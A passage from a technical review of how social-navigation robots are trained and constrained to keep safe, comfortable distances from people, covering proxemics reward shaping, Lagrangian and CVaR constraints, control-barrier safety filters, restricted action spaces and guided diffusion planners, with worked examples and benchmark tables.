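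Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, base their reward on Hall's zones. Each person is surrounded by a field made of four bell curves, centred at distances of 0, 0.45, 1.0 and 2.6 m, with heights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The total is about 0.62 at the person's position, 0.42 at 0.45 m and 0.22 at 1 m. The fields of all visible people are added together and compressed to a value below 1. A weighted average over the 5 m around the robot then gives a single cost, *C*ₜ, and the robot receives

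$$r_t = -15\,(C_t - C_{t-1})$$

The robot loses reward as it approaches people and regains it as it leaves. Without discounting, these terms sum to 15(*C*₀ − *C*_T) over a whole trip, so a trip that begins and ends in empty space incurs no net penalty, however close the robot came to people on the way. Training uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so the reward for leaving counts slightly less than the earlier penalty for approaching. Apart from terms for the start and end, the discounted sum is equivalent to a penalty of 15 × 0.01 = 0.15 times *C*ₜ at every step, which is much weaker than the weight of 15 suggests.

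The averaging is also broad, with weights that fall by only about 4% over the first metre from the robot, so *C*ₜ barely changes when the robot moves from 1 m to 0.3 m from one person. The term mainly discourages the robot from entering crowded areas. This fits the sample trajectories, in which the robot takes wide arcs around the crowd.

Soualhi and colleagues added the term to two existing policy designs, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, and tested them in CrowdNav among 15 simulated people. Each cell below gives the result without the term, then with it. The two distance columns cover successful trips only.

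| | Success rate | Smallest distance (m) | Time within 0.45 m of someone (%) | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, circle | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.48 → 0.65 | 11.1 → 6.6 | 11.5 → 12.0 |
| MultiSoc, circle | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 12.5 → 9.2 | 10.7 → 11.7 |
| AttnGraph, corridor | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.16 → 0.67 | 10.9 → 5.5 | 13.4 → 14.4 |
| MultiSoc, corridor | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.71 | 10.1 → 8.2 | 12.4 → 14.5 |

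The robot kept further away in all four cases and took somewhat longer. A field aligned with each person's walking direction is arguably more realistic, but it did worse. AttnGraph spent 11.7% of its time within 0.45 m with this field, compared with 6.6% with the round one. Soualhi and colleagues think the directional field gives a noisier training signal because simulated people turn so often.

### Why fixed weights guarantee no limit

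The improved policies still spent 5% to 9% of their time within 0.45 m of someone. A designer who wanted at most 2% would have to find the right reward weight by trial and error. Soualhi and colleagues found that larger weights kept the robot farther from people but eventually reduced the success rate. They acknowledge that reward shaping is a soft constraint with no guarantee, and propose constrained reinforcement learning as the next step.

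The same weight can also have different effects in different policies. In the corridor, an alternative reward that penalises high closing speeds raised MultiSoc's success rate from 0.60 to 0.77 but lowered AttnGraph's from 0.72 to 0.59. Vaglio and colleagues trained their policy with three learning algorithms on the same reward. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small increments, the robot yielded in 32.4% of the time steps in which someone was in the yield zone, compared with 14.8% and 5.2% for the other two algorithms. The PPO policy also reached the goal most often, in 95.1% of episodes, but it was within 0.5 m of someone 16.5% of the time.

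A weighted sum can also hide the most important failure, which is hitting a person. Falcon, the policy HUMA builds on, has a reward with separate penalties for collisions, for being within 2 m of a person and for blocking someone's predicted path. Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception*, report the results of a competition in which Falcon was the baseline. Falcon hit a person in 39.2% of episodes, and their improved version, which came second of 16, did so in 33.0%. The organisers ranked entries by a weighted sum of success, path efficiency and personal space, and the entry that hit people least often, in 30.8% of episodes, came tenth.

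Reward shaping remains common, however. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) combines progress, turning and comfort in one weighted reward. Its comfort penalty still begins at a surface gap of 0.2 m.

### One multiplier for each cost

The Lagrangian method starts from the limits and adjusts the weights during training. Let *J*_R be the expected total reward, *J*_Cᵢ the expected total of cost *i*, and ℓᵢ its limit. Each cost has a multiplier λᵢ, and the problem becomes

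$$\min_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\,\big(J_{C_i}(\pi)-\ell_i\big)$$

If a policy exceeds a limit, the corresponding multiplier can grow until no amount of reward makes up for the violation. If the policy is within the limit, the multiplier can shrink to zero. In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy with the current multipliers and updating each multiplier from the average cost *C̄*ᵢ over recent episodes:

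$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda_i+\eta\,(\bar C_i-\ell_i)\big)$$

A multiplier rises while its cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but the multiplier never drops below zero. The learning rate η sets the size of the change.

Suppose a robot meets a person at two doorways on every trip. Each time, it can squeeze past, which puts it too close to the person for three time steps, or wait, which blocks the corridor for four. The designer allows an average of four steps of being too close and four of blocking per trip. Both multipliers start at 0.5, η is 0.1, and the two choices earn the same reward, so the policy picks whichever has the lower penalty.

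| | λ for closeness | λ for blocking | Price of passing | Price of waiting | What the policy does | Close steps per trip | Blocking steps per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Passes | 6 | 0 |
| After one update | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | Waits | 0 | 8 |
| After two updates | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | Passes | 6 | 0 |

In the first update, closeness is two steps over its limit and blocking is four under, so the multipliers become 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and 0.5 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.1. The robot now waits at every doorway and breaks the blocking limit. The second update reverses the multipliers, and the robot goes back to squeezing past. Only a policy that passes at between half and two thirds of the doorways meets both limits. Training can settle near such a policy if the policy and the multipliers change slowly, but the designer still has to test the final policy,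 because it may have been saved while the robot was still alternating between waiting and squeezing past.

If both limits were two steps instead of four, the robot would have to pass at at least three quarters of the doorways but could pass at no more than a third. No policy can do both, so the multipliers would keep growing. Designers can cap them. In *CoopUQ* (2026), a method for several robots sharing a space with people, the multiplier starts at 0.1 and can't exceed 5. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, the constraint is again a penalty with a fixed weight. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021), which uses a multiplier to stop a robot arm from knocking objects about, describes the multiplier's starting value as crucial to performance.

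### What a limit on the average allows

Even when training succeeds, the limit applies to an average, so trips without collisions can offset trips with them. With a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode, a robot may hit someone on every tenth trip, which is 20 people a day if it makes 200 trips. Lowering the limit to 0.001 would reduce this to one person every five days, but collisions would then be so rare in training that the algorithm would have little to learn from.

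One remedy is to limit the worst outcomes instead of the average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. If a collision has a cost of 1 and occurs in one episode in ten, the mean cost is 0.1 over all episodes but 1 over the worst tenth. A CVaR limit of 0.1 would allow at most one collision in 100 episodes, which is ten times as strict as the same limit on the overall mean. It is still a limit on an average, so it doesn't forbid any particular collision. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) trains a crowd-navigation policy with CVaR.

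### SoNIC: limiting intrusions instead of collisions

*SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) presents the most detailed test of the Lagrangian method in crowds. Its policy uses predictions of where people will walk and estimates of how wrong those predictions are likely to be. The estimates come from adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts an error margin as new observations come in.

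Suppose the robot predicts where a person will be two time steps later, then measures how far the prediction was from the person's actual position. If the error is larger than the current margin, the margin grows by 0.9γ, where γ is a learning rate, not the discount factor. Otherwise it shrinks by 0.1γ. With γ = 0.1, the margin grows by 9 cm after a miss and shrinks by 1 cm after a hit, so it holds steady when nine predictions in ten fall inside it. The method makes no assumption about how people move, but it guarantees 90% coverage only over the long run, and it reacts to a sudden turn only after a prediction has failed.

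Yao and colleagues run three estimators with different learning rates and choose between them according to past accuracy. (The printed formula for accuracy penalises a margin that is too large nine times as heavily as one that is too small, which is the wrong way round for 90% coverage and is presumably a notation error.)

Each person has three buffers. The one around their current position requires a surface gap of 0.25 m, and the ones around their next two predicted positions require a gap equal to the error margin. At every step, the cost is proportional to the robot's deepest intrusion into any buffer. The cost limit corresponds to an average of about 0.16 m of total intrusion per episode. A single multiplier is used, starting at 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.0016.

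Yao and colleagues chose to limit intrusions rather than collisions because a collision happens at most once, at the end of an episode, and the algorithm must then determine which of many earlier actions caused it. Intrusions give immediate feedback, even in successful episodes. The reward still accounts for collisions, with a penalty of 20 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal.

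They tested the policy in CrowdNav with 20 people in a 12 m square. The people couldn't see the robot and often changed direction without warning. The main baseline was CrowdNav++, an earlier policy that Soualhi and colleagues call AttnGraph. The first four result columns are for the same kind of crowd as in training. In the "rushing" test, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2.0 m/s, compared with a maximum of 1.5 m/s in training. In the last test, the people moved according to the social force model instead of ORCA.

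| | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Time in people's future paths (%) | Time to goal (s) | Success, rushing (%) | Success, social force (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 67.8 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 22.8 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.8 | 13.2 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| Retuned, no error margins | 92.7 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 74.2 | 95.7 |
| With error margins as input | 94.1 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
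| With margins and a fixed intrusion penalty | 94.9 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 80.5 | 98.4 |
| With margins and a limit on collisions | 93.8 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 19.9 | 82.5 | 96.3 |
| SoNIC | 96.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 17.5 | 87.2 | 99.0 |

SoNIC's success rate of 96.93% is 10 percentage points higher than CrowdNav++'s (the 11.67% in the abstract is the relative increase). More than half of this gain comes from retuning alone, without error margins or constraints. The fixed penalty used the same intrusion cost as the constraint, so it is the best baseline for judging the constraint's contribution. Compared with the fixed penalty, the constraint raised success by two percentage points and reduced collisions from 5.1% to 2.9%, but trips took four seconds longer.

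That comparison is between a cautious policy and a faster one. Yao and colleagues also trained SoNIC with looser limits, and at twice the original limit it reached the goal in 13.6 s, with 94.6% success and 5.4% collisions. The fixed-penalty policy took 13.5 s, with 94.9% success and 5.1% collisions. The two methods therefore perform about the same at equal speed, although the results for looser limits come from only one training run each. The multiplier's advantage is that the designer can choose a limit and get a policy whose average cost ends up close to it, without searching for the right weight. The policy also intrudes about as much as the limit allows, because intruding saves time.

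The row with a limit on collisions supports the argument for limiting intrusions. The limit was 3%, but the trained policy collided in 5.7% of episodes. SoNIC, which had no explicit limit on collisions, collided in just under 3%.

A limit met in training doesn't necessarily hold in a different crowd. Among rushing people, SoNIC's collision rate rose from 2.9% to 12.8%, although it still did better than the other methods. Whether the simulated people reacted to the robot mattered even more. When Yao and colleagues trained the policy among people who avoided the robot and tested it among people who didn't, it collided in 49.5% of episodes. The policy trained among people who ignored the robot had a collision rate of 0.08% when tested among people who avoided it. Vaglio and colleagues also train their robot among people who don't react to it, for the same reason.

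Some of SoNIC's success on the benchmark may also depend on space that a real corridor wouldn't have. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) reports that in commonly used crowd simulations without boundaries, a robot can leave the area and go around the crowd. SoNIC's paths averaged 24.3 m, although the start and goal were at most 12 m apart, and Yao and colleagues describe the robot as moving out of the crowd to avoid being surrounded. They also ran the policy on a small wheeled robot among people on an outdoor terrace, but they report no success or collision rates for those trials.

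*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) presents a newer method than SoNIC that uses the same formulation and is designed to handle unfamiliar crowds. The CVaR paper replaces the circular error margins with ellipses, which can extend further in the direction where predictions are less certain.

### A humanoid with a formal definition of comfort

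SoNIC has one constraint. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses three for the Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid. They cover being too close to an obstacle or person, exceeding a joint limit, and colliding with its own body. The limit for each constraint is zero.

Comfort can also be defined mathematically. The interactive comfortable space is a smaller set within the set of safe states, in which the robot does not disturb people nearby. A policy is safe if, from any safe starting state, it stays in the safe set with probability 1. It is comfortable if it is safe and, from any comfortable starting state, stays in the comfortable set with probability 1. This hard constraint is far stricter than a limit on an average.

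The training doesn't enforce this definition. Comfort affects training only through weighted rewards, including one that is highest when the robot is 1.2 m from a person and others based on its speed and acceleration towards obstacles. In the printed table, a minus sign in the formula and a negative weight cancel out, presumably by mistake, so the robot would be rewarded for approaching quickly. Only the distance cost concerns people, and it treats them like any other obstacle.

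To make the robot react before it is too close, Wang and colleagues use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive where the robot is safe. Here it is *h*, the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required minimum. The robot should satisfy

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k$$

so the closer it is, the less it may approach in one step. If *h* is 0.40 m and γ is 0.2, then *h* must be at least 0.32 m at the next step. Closing in by 12 cm would leave 0.28 m and incur a cost of 0.04. Training penalises such violations but doesn't block the action. That would take a safety filter, which checks commands while the robot is moving.

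The algorithm, penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O), uses fixed weights, unlike the Lagrangian method. Each penalty applies only while its estimated cost is over the limit, so reducing the cost further below the limit has no benefit. A limit of zero penalises any expected violation, but the policy may still commit some if the weight is finite.

In ten runs over a 6 m course, the full method was within 0.6 m of an obstacle for 0.8 s. The same algorithm with fewer safety and comfort features was that close for 1.2 s, and ordinary PPO with a proximity penalty for 1.7 s. None of the three policies is safe by the paper's definition, although the two constrained ones came closer to meeting it. The test was also lenient, because it used a 0.6 m threshold while the text gives the safety margin as 0.8 m. The obstacles on this course were static, so the "uncomfortable" time that Wang and colleagues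 report measures how close the robot came to objects, not how people felt.

In a separate simulation with moving humanoids, the success rates were 86% for the full method, 70% for the simpler constrained version and 56% for PPO. It isn't clear what caused the improvement, because Wang and colleagues describe the simpler version in one place as lacking only the comfort rewards and in another as having a cost based on distance alone.

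### Separate limits for separate people

Searches found only one clear case of a learned navigation policy with two or more separate costs that constrain how the robot treats people. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) uses the Lagrangian method to train a robot to follow one person through a crowd, with separate costs for its distance to that person, its intrusions on other pedestrians, and its distance from obstacles. Training holds the first cost at a desired level, and the other two have upper limits.

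The two constraints that involve people conflict, as closeness and blocking do at the doorway. When the crowd closes behind the person being followed, the robot must either fall back or push through. With separate thresholds, a designer can limit how much the robot intrudes on strangers without changing the following distance.

Both costs are still about distance. The searches found no policy with separate limits on, for example, surface gap, speed near people and passing on the wrong side, although the CMDP framework allows all three. One reason may be that each new cost needs its own limit and multiplier, and usually its own estimate of future violations. Benchmarks also give researchers little incentive to add limits, because they mostly rank policies by success rate, and a policy that meets three courtesy limits will often be slower and no more successful than one that doesn't.

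## How are constraints enforced while the robot is moving?

A policy trained to satisfy constraints on average can still violate them on a particular trip. Ruling out a particular command requires a mechanism that acts while the robot is moving. A safety filter checks each command the policy chooses and changes it if necessary. A restricted action space lets the policy choose only from acceptable commands. If the policy generates whole paths instead of single commands, guidance can steer each path towards satisfying the constraints as the policy generates it.

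### A distance constraint becomes a speed limit

Many safety filters use a control barrier function *h*, which Wang and colleagues turned into a training cost for their humanoid. For a minimum surface gap of 0.5 m, *h* = *g* − 0.5. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition that every command must satisfy:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a rate the designer chooses. The constraint allows *h* to shrink quickly when the robot is far from the person, but does not allow it to shrink at all at the edge of the safe region, where *h* is zero.

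Suppose the robot drives straight at a standing person at speed *v*. The gap shrinks at the same speed, so *ḣ* = −*v*, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,(g - 0.5)$$

With α at 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.0 m/s when the gap is 1.5 m, at up to 0.3 m/s when it is 0.8 m, and not at all when it is 0.5 m. The distance constraint acts as a speed limit that decreases as the robot approaches. A robot that always drives at the limit takes 1.2 s to close the gap from 1.5 m to 0.8 m, and it never reaches 0.5 m.

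The rate α must be low enough that the robot can brake as hard as the limit requires. A robot that follows the limit slows down at α*v, which is 1 m/s² at 1.0 m/s when α is 1 per second. With α at 2 per second, the robot may drive at 2.0 m/s when the gap is 1.5 m, but it then has to brake at 4 m/s², twice the deceleration assumed in the stopping-distance table.

The filter applies the condition by solving a small optimisation problem at every time step:

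$$\min_{\mathbf v}\ \lVert \mathbf v - \mathbf v_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot\mathbf v \ge -\alpha h$$

The filter looks for the velocity closest to the policy's command that satisfies the condition. The gradient ∇*h* points directly away from the person, so the condition limits only the robot's speed towards the person. For example, a robot that can also move sideways might have a gap of 0.8 m to a person straight ahead. If the policy commands 0.2 m/s forward, the filter changes nothing. If it commands 0.8 m/s forward and 0.2 m/s to the left, the filter cuts the forward speed to 0.3 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

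Each further constraint adds an inequality to the same problem. If a second person stands 0.6 m to the left, leftward motion may not exceed 0.1 m/s, and the command becomes 0.3 m/s forward and 0.1 m/s to the left. A speed limit of 0.5 m/s within 1.2 m of people restricts the command directly, without a barrier function. This limit is useful because the barrier condition does not limit the speed of a robot moving at right angles to the line between it and a person. A keep-right rule could be added as a cap on leftward motion while someone is approaching. If no command satisfies all the inequalities, the robot needs a fallback.

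### What the guarantee assumes

If the robot starts in the safe region and every command satisfies the condition, the robot stays there, so this is a hard constraint. But the proof assumes that the filter has accurate values for the gap and the person's motion, and that the robot executes every command exactly.

Walking people are the greatest difficulty. When a person approaches at speed *v*ₕ, the limit on the robot's speed falls to α(*g* − 0.5) − *v*ₕ. At a gap of 1.5 m and a walking speed of 1.34 m/s, this is −0.34 m/s, so the robot has to back away. To keep driving forward at 0.5 m/s, it would need a gap of at least 2.34 m. If the filter assumes that people stand still, its guarantee doesn't cover this encounter. A sensor that overestimates the gap by 10 cm also lets the robot come within 0.4 m of a person instead of 0.5 m.

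The condition also describes continuous motion, whereas a real robot receives a new command only every so often. Yang and colleagues work out what this costs. With a time step Δ*t*, after *k* steps,

$$h_k \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\,h_0 - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\Delta t}$$

where μ bounds the error from treating *h* as a straight line over one step. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. For a robot driving straight at a standing person it is zero anyway, so with α at 1 per second and a step of 0.1 s, *h* falls from 1.0 to no less than 0.9 and then 0.81. (Wang and colleagues' inequality is the same one, with γ = αΔ*t*.) The theorem concerns a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. A humanoid has to turn that velocity into steps, which the theorem doesn't cover.

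A predictive safety filter relaxes some of these assumptions. It simulates several steps ahead and accepts a command only if the robot could still reach a state where it can stay safe, such as a standstill. This accounts for limited braking, and it can allow for errors in the robot model if the designer can bound them. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note that such filters need more computation while the robot is moving but less preparation beforehand. Designers can also derive a barrier function from a verification calculation instead of writing one by hand.

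### When the filter and the policy work against each other

A filter that changes commands as little as possible can stop a robot permanently. Suppose a person stands exactly between the robot and its goal, and the policy always commands straight ahead. The filter reduces forward speed but adds no sideways motion, so the robot creeps towards the 0.5 m limit and stays there, although there is room on both sides. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists such unwanted resting points among the side effects of barrier filters, along with endless loops and unbounded paths. Its method adjusts the controller and the filter jointly, which removed unwanted resting points in simulated obstacle avoidance and kept the system in its safe region. However, the method is for linear systems with linear controllers, not for the neural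 networks used as crowd-navigation policies.

Another symptom is chattering, where the robot jerks because the policy keeps commanding a forbidden move and the filter keeps blocking it. People in Jafari's hallway study rated the smoothest robots among the most comfortable, so a chattering robot could make people uncomfortable even if it kept every distance limit.

The objection is right about filters that a designer adds to a finished policy. The obvious remedy is to train the policy with the filter already in place, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0, that had to follow a path within set boundaries. They made three changes to training:

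- The filter corrected the policy's commands during practice, so the drone never left the safe region.
- The policy lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction.
- Episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe way to continue.

In the robot example, a command of 0.8 m/s that the filter cuts to 0.3 m/s would add a penalty of 0.25 times the penalty weight. The policy therefore learns to avoid such commands before the robot has invaded anyone's space. On the real drone, a policy trained without the filter followed the path poorly once the filter was switched on, while a policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also report faster learning and less chattering.

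When the policy proposes 0.8 m/s but the filter slows the robot to 0.3 m/s, the learning algorithm could record either speed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the network that estimates future reward, on the executed 0.3 m/s, because that speed produced the outcome. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend recording the proposed 0.8 m/s for algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's choices. This treats the filter as part of the policy's environment. They accept either speed for algorithms that can learn from another controller's data.

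A policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it. The penalty on corrections reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues nevertheless use the filter only in training, along with a reward based on the barrier function, because a humanoid has little computing power to spare and noisy estimates of its own position. They then run the policy alone on a Unitree G1 humanoid, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Without the filter, safety is no longer guaranteed, and the robot relies on a learned tendency to behave safely in conditions like those of training.

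*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead keeps the same filter in training and in use, so that the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it. The filter searches for the nearest command that a neural network classifies as safe. If it finds none within a fixed number of attempts, a learned fallback takes over. The protection is therefore limited by the network's accuracy.

For a robot moving among people, it looks best to train the policy with the safety filter on and keep the filter on during deployment, although the evidence comes from drones, static obstacles and games. None of these experiments measured how pedestrians respond to a filtered policy.

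### Limits built into the action space

The conflict between policy and filter would disappear if the policy could not output forbidden commands. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (October 2026) presents a policy called JESSI that partly achieves this. JESSI drives a robot with two powered wheels. Such a robot can reach its top speed only when going straight, because turning requires one wheel to run slower than the other. If the robot can't reverse, its possible commands form a triangle with corners at full speed ahead, turning left on the spot, and turning right on the spot.

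The policy outputs three weights that are never negative and always add up to one. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over such sets of weights. The command is the weighted average of the triangle's three corners. If the top speed is 1 m/s, the fastest turn is 2 rad/s, and the weights are 0.5 for straight ahead, 0.3 for left and 0.2 for right, the robot drives at 0.5 m/s and turns left at 0.2 rad/s. No set of weights can produce a command outside the triangle, so the limits on speed and turning are hard constraints, even while the policy is exploring at random.

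JESSI also shrinks the triangle at every time step, using the latest lidar scan, so that the robot's next position won't overlap any point the scanner has measured. In a simplified example, if a wall is 0.1 m ahead and the next command comes in 0.25 s, the robot may drive at no more than 0.4 m/s. The corner for straight ahead moves from 1 m/s to 0.4 m/s, so the weights that gave 0.5 m/s before now give 0.2 m/s. A filter would have lowered the original command only to 0.4 m/s. Bounding scales down every forward speed near an obstacle, including speeds that were already safe.

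This bound protects the robot from static obstacles. A scan shows only where people are now, and a pedestrian covers about 0.34 m in 0.25 s. JESSI's behaviour towards people therefore depends on the reward and on a separate network that estimates their positions and velocities from the scans. The reward includes a penalty of 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle, but it treats comfort only as a preference. At a surface gap of 0.1 m, the comfort penalty is 0.0125 per step, so it would take 80 such steps to cancel the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, ignoring discounting and the other terms.

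The designers tested JESSI in nine kinds of simulated scene, including doorways and corridors, with up to ten people and five obstacles. As a baseline, they used a plain policy that maps lidar scans directly to commands, with and without the restricted action space. The dynamic window approach is a long-established planner that uses hand-written rules to score possible velocities, and DRA-MPPI is a planner that estimates collision risk.

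| | Reached goal (%) | Hit an obstacle (%) | Hit a person (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Path more than 0.5 m from everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JESSI, perception and policy trained together | 94.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 90.1 |
| Plain policy | 86.3 | 12.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 87.6 |
| Plain policy, restricted actions | 92.9 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 85.0 |
| Dynamic window approach | 67.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 79.7 |
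| DRA-MPPI | 79.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 93.5 |

The effect of the restriction is clearest in the two plain policies, where it cut collisions with obstacles from 12.6% to 1.5%. But the robot ran out of time more often, so it seems to have stalled in some runs where it would otherwise have crashed. The restriction did not improve comfort, since the restricted version spent slightly more of its path close to people.

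The bound did not prevent every collision with obstacles, possibly because the simulated lidar adds noise and randomly replaces some readings with the maximum range, which can make part of a wall disappear. The low rates of hitting people are weak evidence of how well any of these methods avoids them, because the simulated people could see the robot and avoided it. Even the plain policy hit someone in only 0.2% of episodes. In a more open setting, with standing people as the obstacles, JESSI reached its goal in 99.9% of episodes and hit nothing.

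JESSI also ran on two real robots, a TurtleBot4 with an all-round lidar and a Loomo with a depth camera, after further training in simulation for each one's sensor. The Loomo's camera covers only about 60° and 4 m ahead, so the bound can't account for anything beside the robot. The policy needed 20 ms per command on an ordinary laptop processor, which is fast enough for real use, but the JESSI paper gives no success or collision rates for these trials.

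### Moving along the constraint

JESSI's triangle shrinks according to a single scan. An earlier method reshapes the action space continuously, and for any constraint that the designer can write as a smooth function. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, start from an inequality such as 0.5 − *g* ≤ 0 and add a slack variable μ that turns it into an equation. In the simplest version,

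$$0.5 - g + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 = 0$$

The combinations of *g* and μ that solve this equation form a curve, or a surface when there are more variables, called the constraint manifold. The policy chooses only movements along this manifold, in its tangent space. Near the limit, μ approaches zero and the curve runs almost parallel to the μ axis, so moving along it hardly changes the gap. Projecting a command to approach a standing person at 1 m/s onto this curve gives 0.67 m/s at a gap of 1.5 m, 0.38 m/s at 0.8 m and zero at 0.5 m. The result resembles the barrier function's speed limit, but here the projection changes the effect of the policy's actions, and no later step overrides them. Liu and colleagues replace the squared slack with a function that leaves commands almost unchanged far from the limit.

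The method needs the velocity of moving obstacles to compensate for their motion. In a simulated room, a wheeled robot learned to reach its goal while another robot drove around without reacting to it. The learned policy got closer to the goal and had far fewer collisions than policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or with a simple corrective layer. However, a hand-written controller with the same restricted action space did better than the learned policy, which suggests that the restriction contributed more than the learning in this open room with one moving obstacle.

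Liu and colleagues also tested the method near a real person, with a robot arm that delivered a cup while someone reached across the table and looked at a phone. In 25 trials, the arm never touched the person, and its closest approach averaged 18.5 cm. A motion-capture system supplied the person's position. They acknowledge that the method's safety depends on near-perfect perception and on a robot that tracks its commands closely. Even in simulation, training for this task produced about nine collisions in two million steps.

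### Guiding a planner that generates whole paths

Because a diffusion model refines its path in many small steps, the designer can intervene at each one. *SAGE* (Hu, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) imposes five constraints this way on a model that was not trained on them. The model predicts the movements of people and vehicles over the next 4.8 s and plans paths for one or more robots at the same time. Each constraint contributes to a penalty, called an energy, that is low when the robots comply.

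| Constraint | Requirement | Energy term and weight |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Keep a safety margin from people and vehicles | Collision, 2.0 |
| C2 | Keep a safety margin from other robots | Collision, 2.0 |
| C3 | Stay within limits on speed, sideways speed and rate of turn | Kinematic, 0.1 |
| C4 | Keep anyone ahead outside an ellipse around the robot | Social, 1.0 |
| C5 | End close to the assigned waypoint | Goal, 0.3 |

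For pedestrians, the ellipse extends 2.0 m forward and 1.0 m to each side. It is larger for cyclists and skaters and smaller for vehicles. C4 applies only to people ahead of the robot, so a robot that cuts in just in front of somebody complies with C4 as soon as that person is behind it.

At each refinement, the software estimates the finished path and applies the small change in the robots' velocities that would reduce the total energy fastest. It leaves the predictions for everyone else unchanged, then adds some noise back before the next refinement. The designer can add or remove a constraint without retraining the model. With three robots and 50 people and vehicles, guidance increased planning time from 85 ms to 92 ms.

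Hu and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on recordings of pedestrians (ETH/UCY) and of a university campus with cyclists and vehicles (SDD). In the ETH/UCY recordings, one pedestrian stood in for the robot. The figures below give the share of encounters, counted at every time step, in which a robot broke the limit, first without guidance and then with it.

| | Safety margin (%) | Social ellipse (%) | Personal space (%) |
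|---|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | 4.41 → 3.53 | 14.79 → 12.48 | 35.60 → 34.57 |
| SDD | 17.63 → 17.29 | 9.25 → 6.79 | 16.12 → 15.76 |
| Simulation, 12 robots | 3.99 → 3.79 | 2.05 → 1.91 | Not reported |

(The safety-margin figure for SDD is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by type, which puts pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles all below 1.3% with guidance. Perhaps the total includes encounters between robots.)

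Violations fell in every case, but mostly by a little, partly because Hu and colleagues limit the size of each correction to keep the path realistic. If that limit applies to each robot's path separately, as their description suggests, the final correction can move the end of a path by at most about 7 cm. A path that is still 20 cm too close to someone before that correction will stay too close. The software also allows corrected speeds of up to 1.25 times the limit in C3. On SDD, robots exceeded that limit about 3% of the time with or without guidance.

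The energy terms also compete with one another, like penalties in a reward. In a separate test on SDD, raising the weight of the goal term from 0 to 2.0 increased the share of robots that reached their waypoints from 21% to 32%, but violations of the social ellipse rose from 0.25% to 0.44%. Even with the goal weight at 0, guidance didn't eliminate violations. It makes compliant paths more likely, whereas a filter rejects paths that don't comply. The calculation also relies on predicted positions, so a path that complies given those predictions may still bring the robot too close to a person who turns.

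Guidance can have a much larger effect than the main results show. In another test on ETH/UCY, which used separately trained models, guidance reduced violations of the ellipse from 17–21% to 2–3%, although the paths also strayed further from the recorded ones. A planner based on the social force model, with no learning, entered the ellipse in 0.49% of simulated encounters, compared with 1.85% for SAGE. However, it was an average of 9.4 m from its waypoints when time ran out, compared with 5.6 m for SAGE. None of these tests involved a real robot, and the people in the recordings could not react to one.

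### Adjustable manners with a separate check on clearance

*SoGuDiff*, from September 2026, guides a diffusion planner without a written penalty. Its user sets four style inputs, each from −1 to 1: how much space the robot leaves, which side it passes on, how readily it yields, and how far it avoids splitting groups. During training, each demonstration varied only one of these inputs. When the robot is in use, the network predicts how to refine the path with and without each style, and the planner adds a multiple of the difference:

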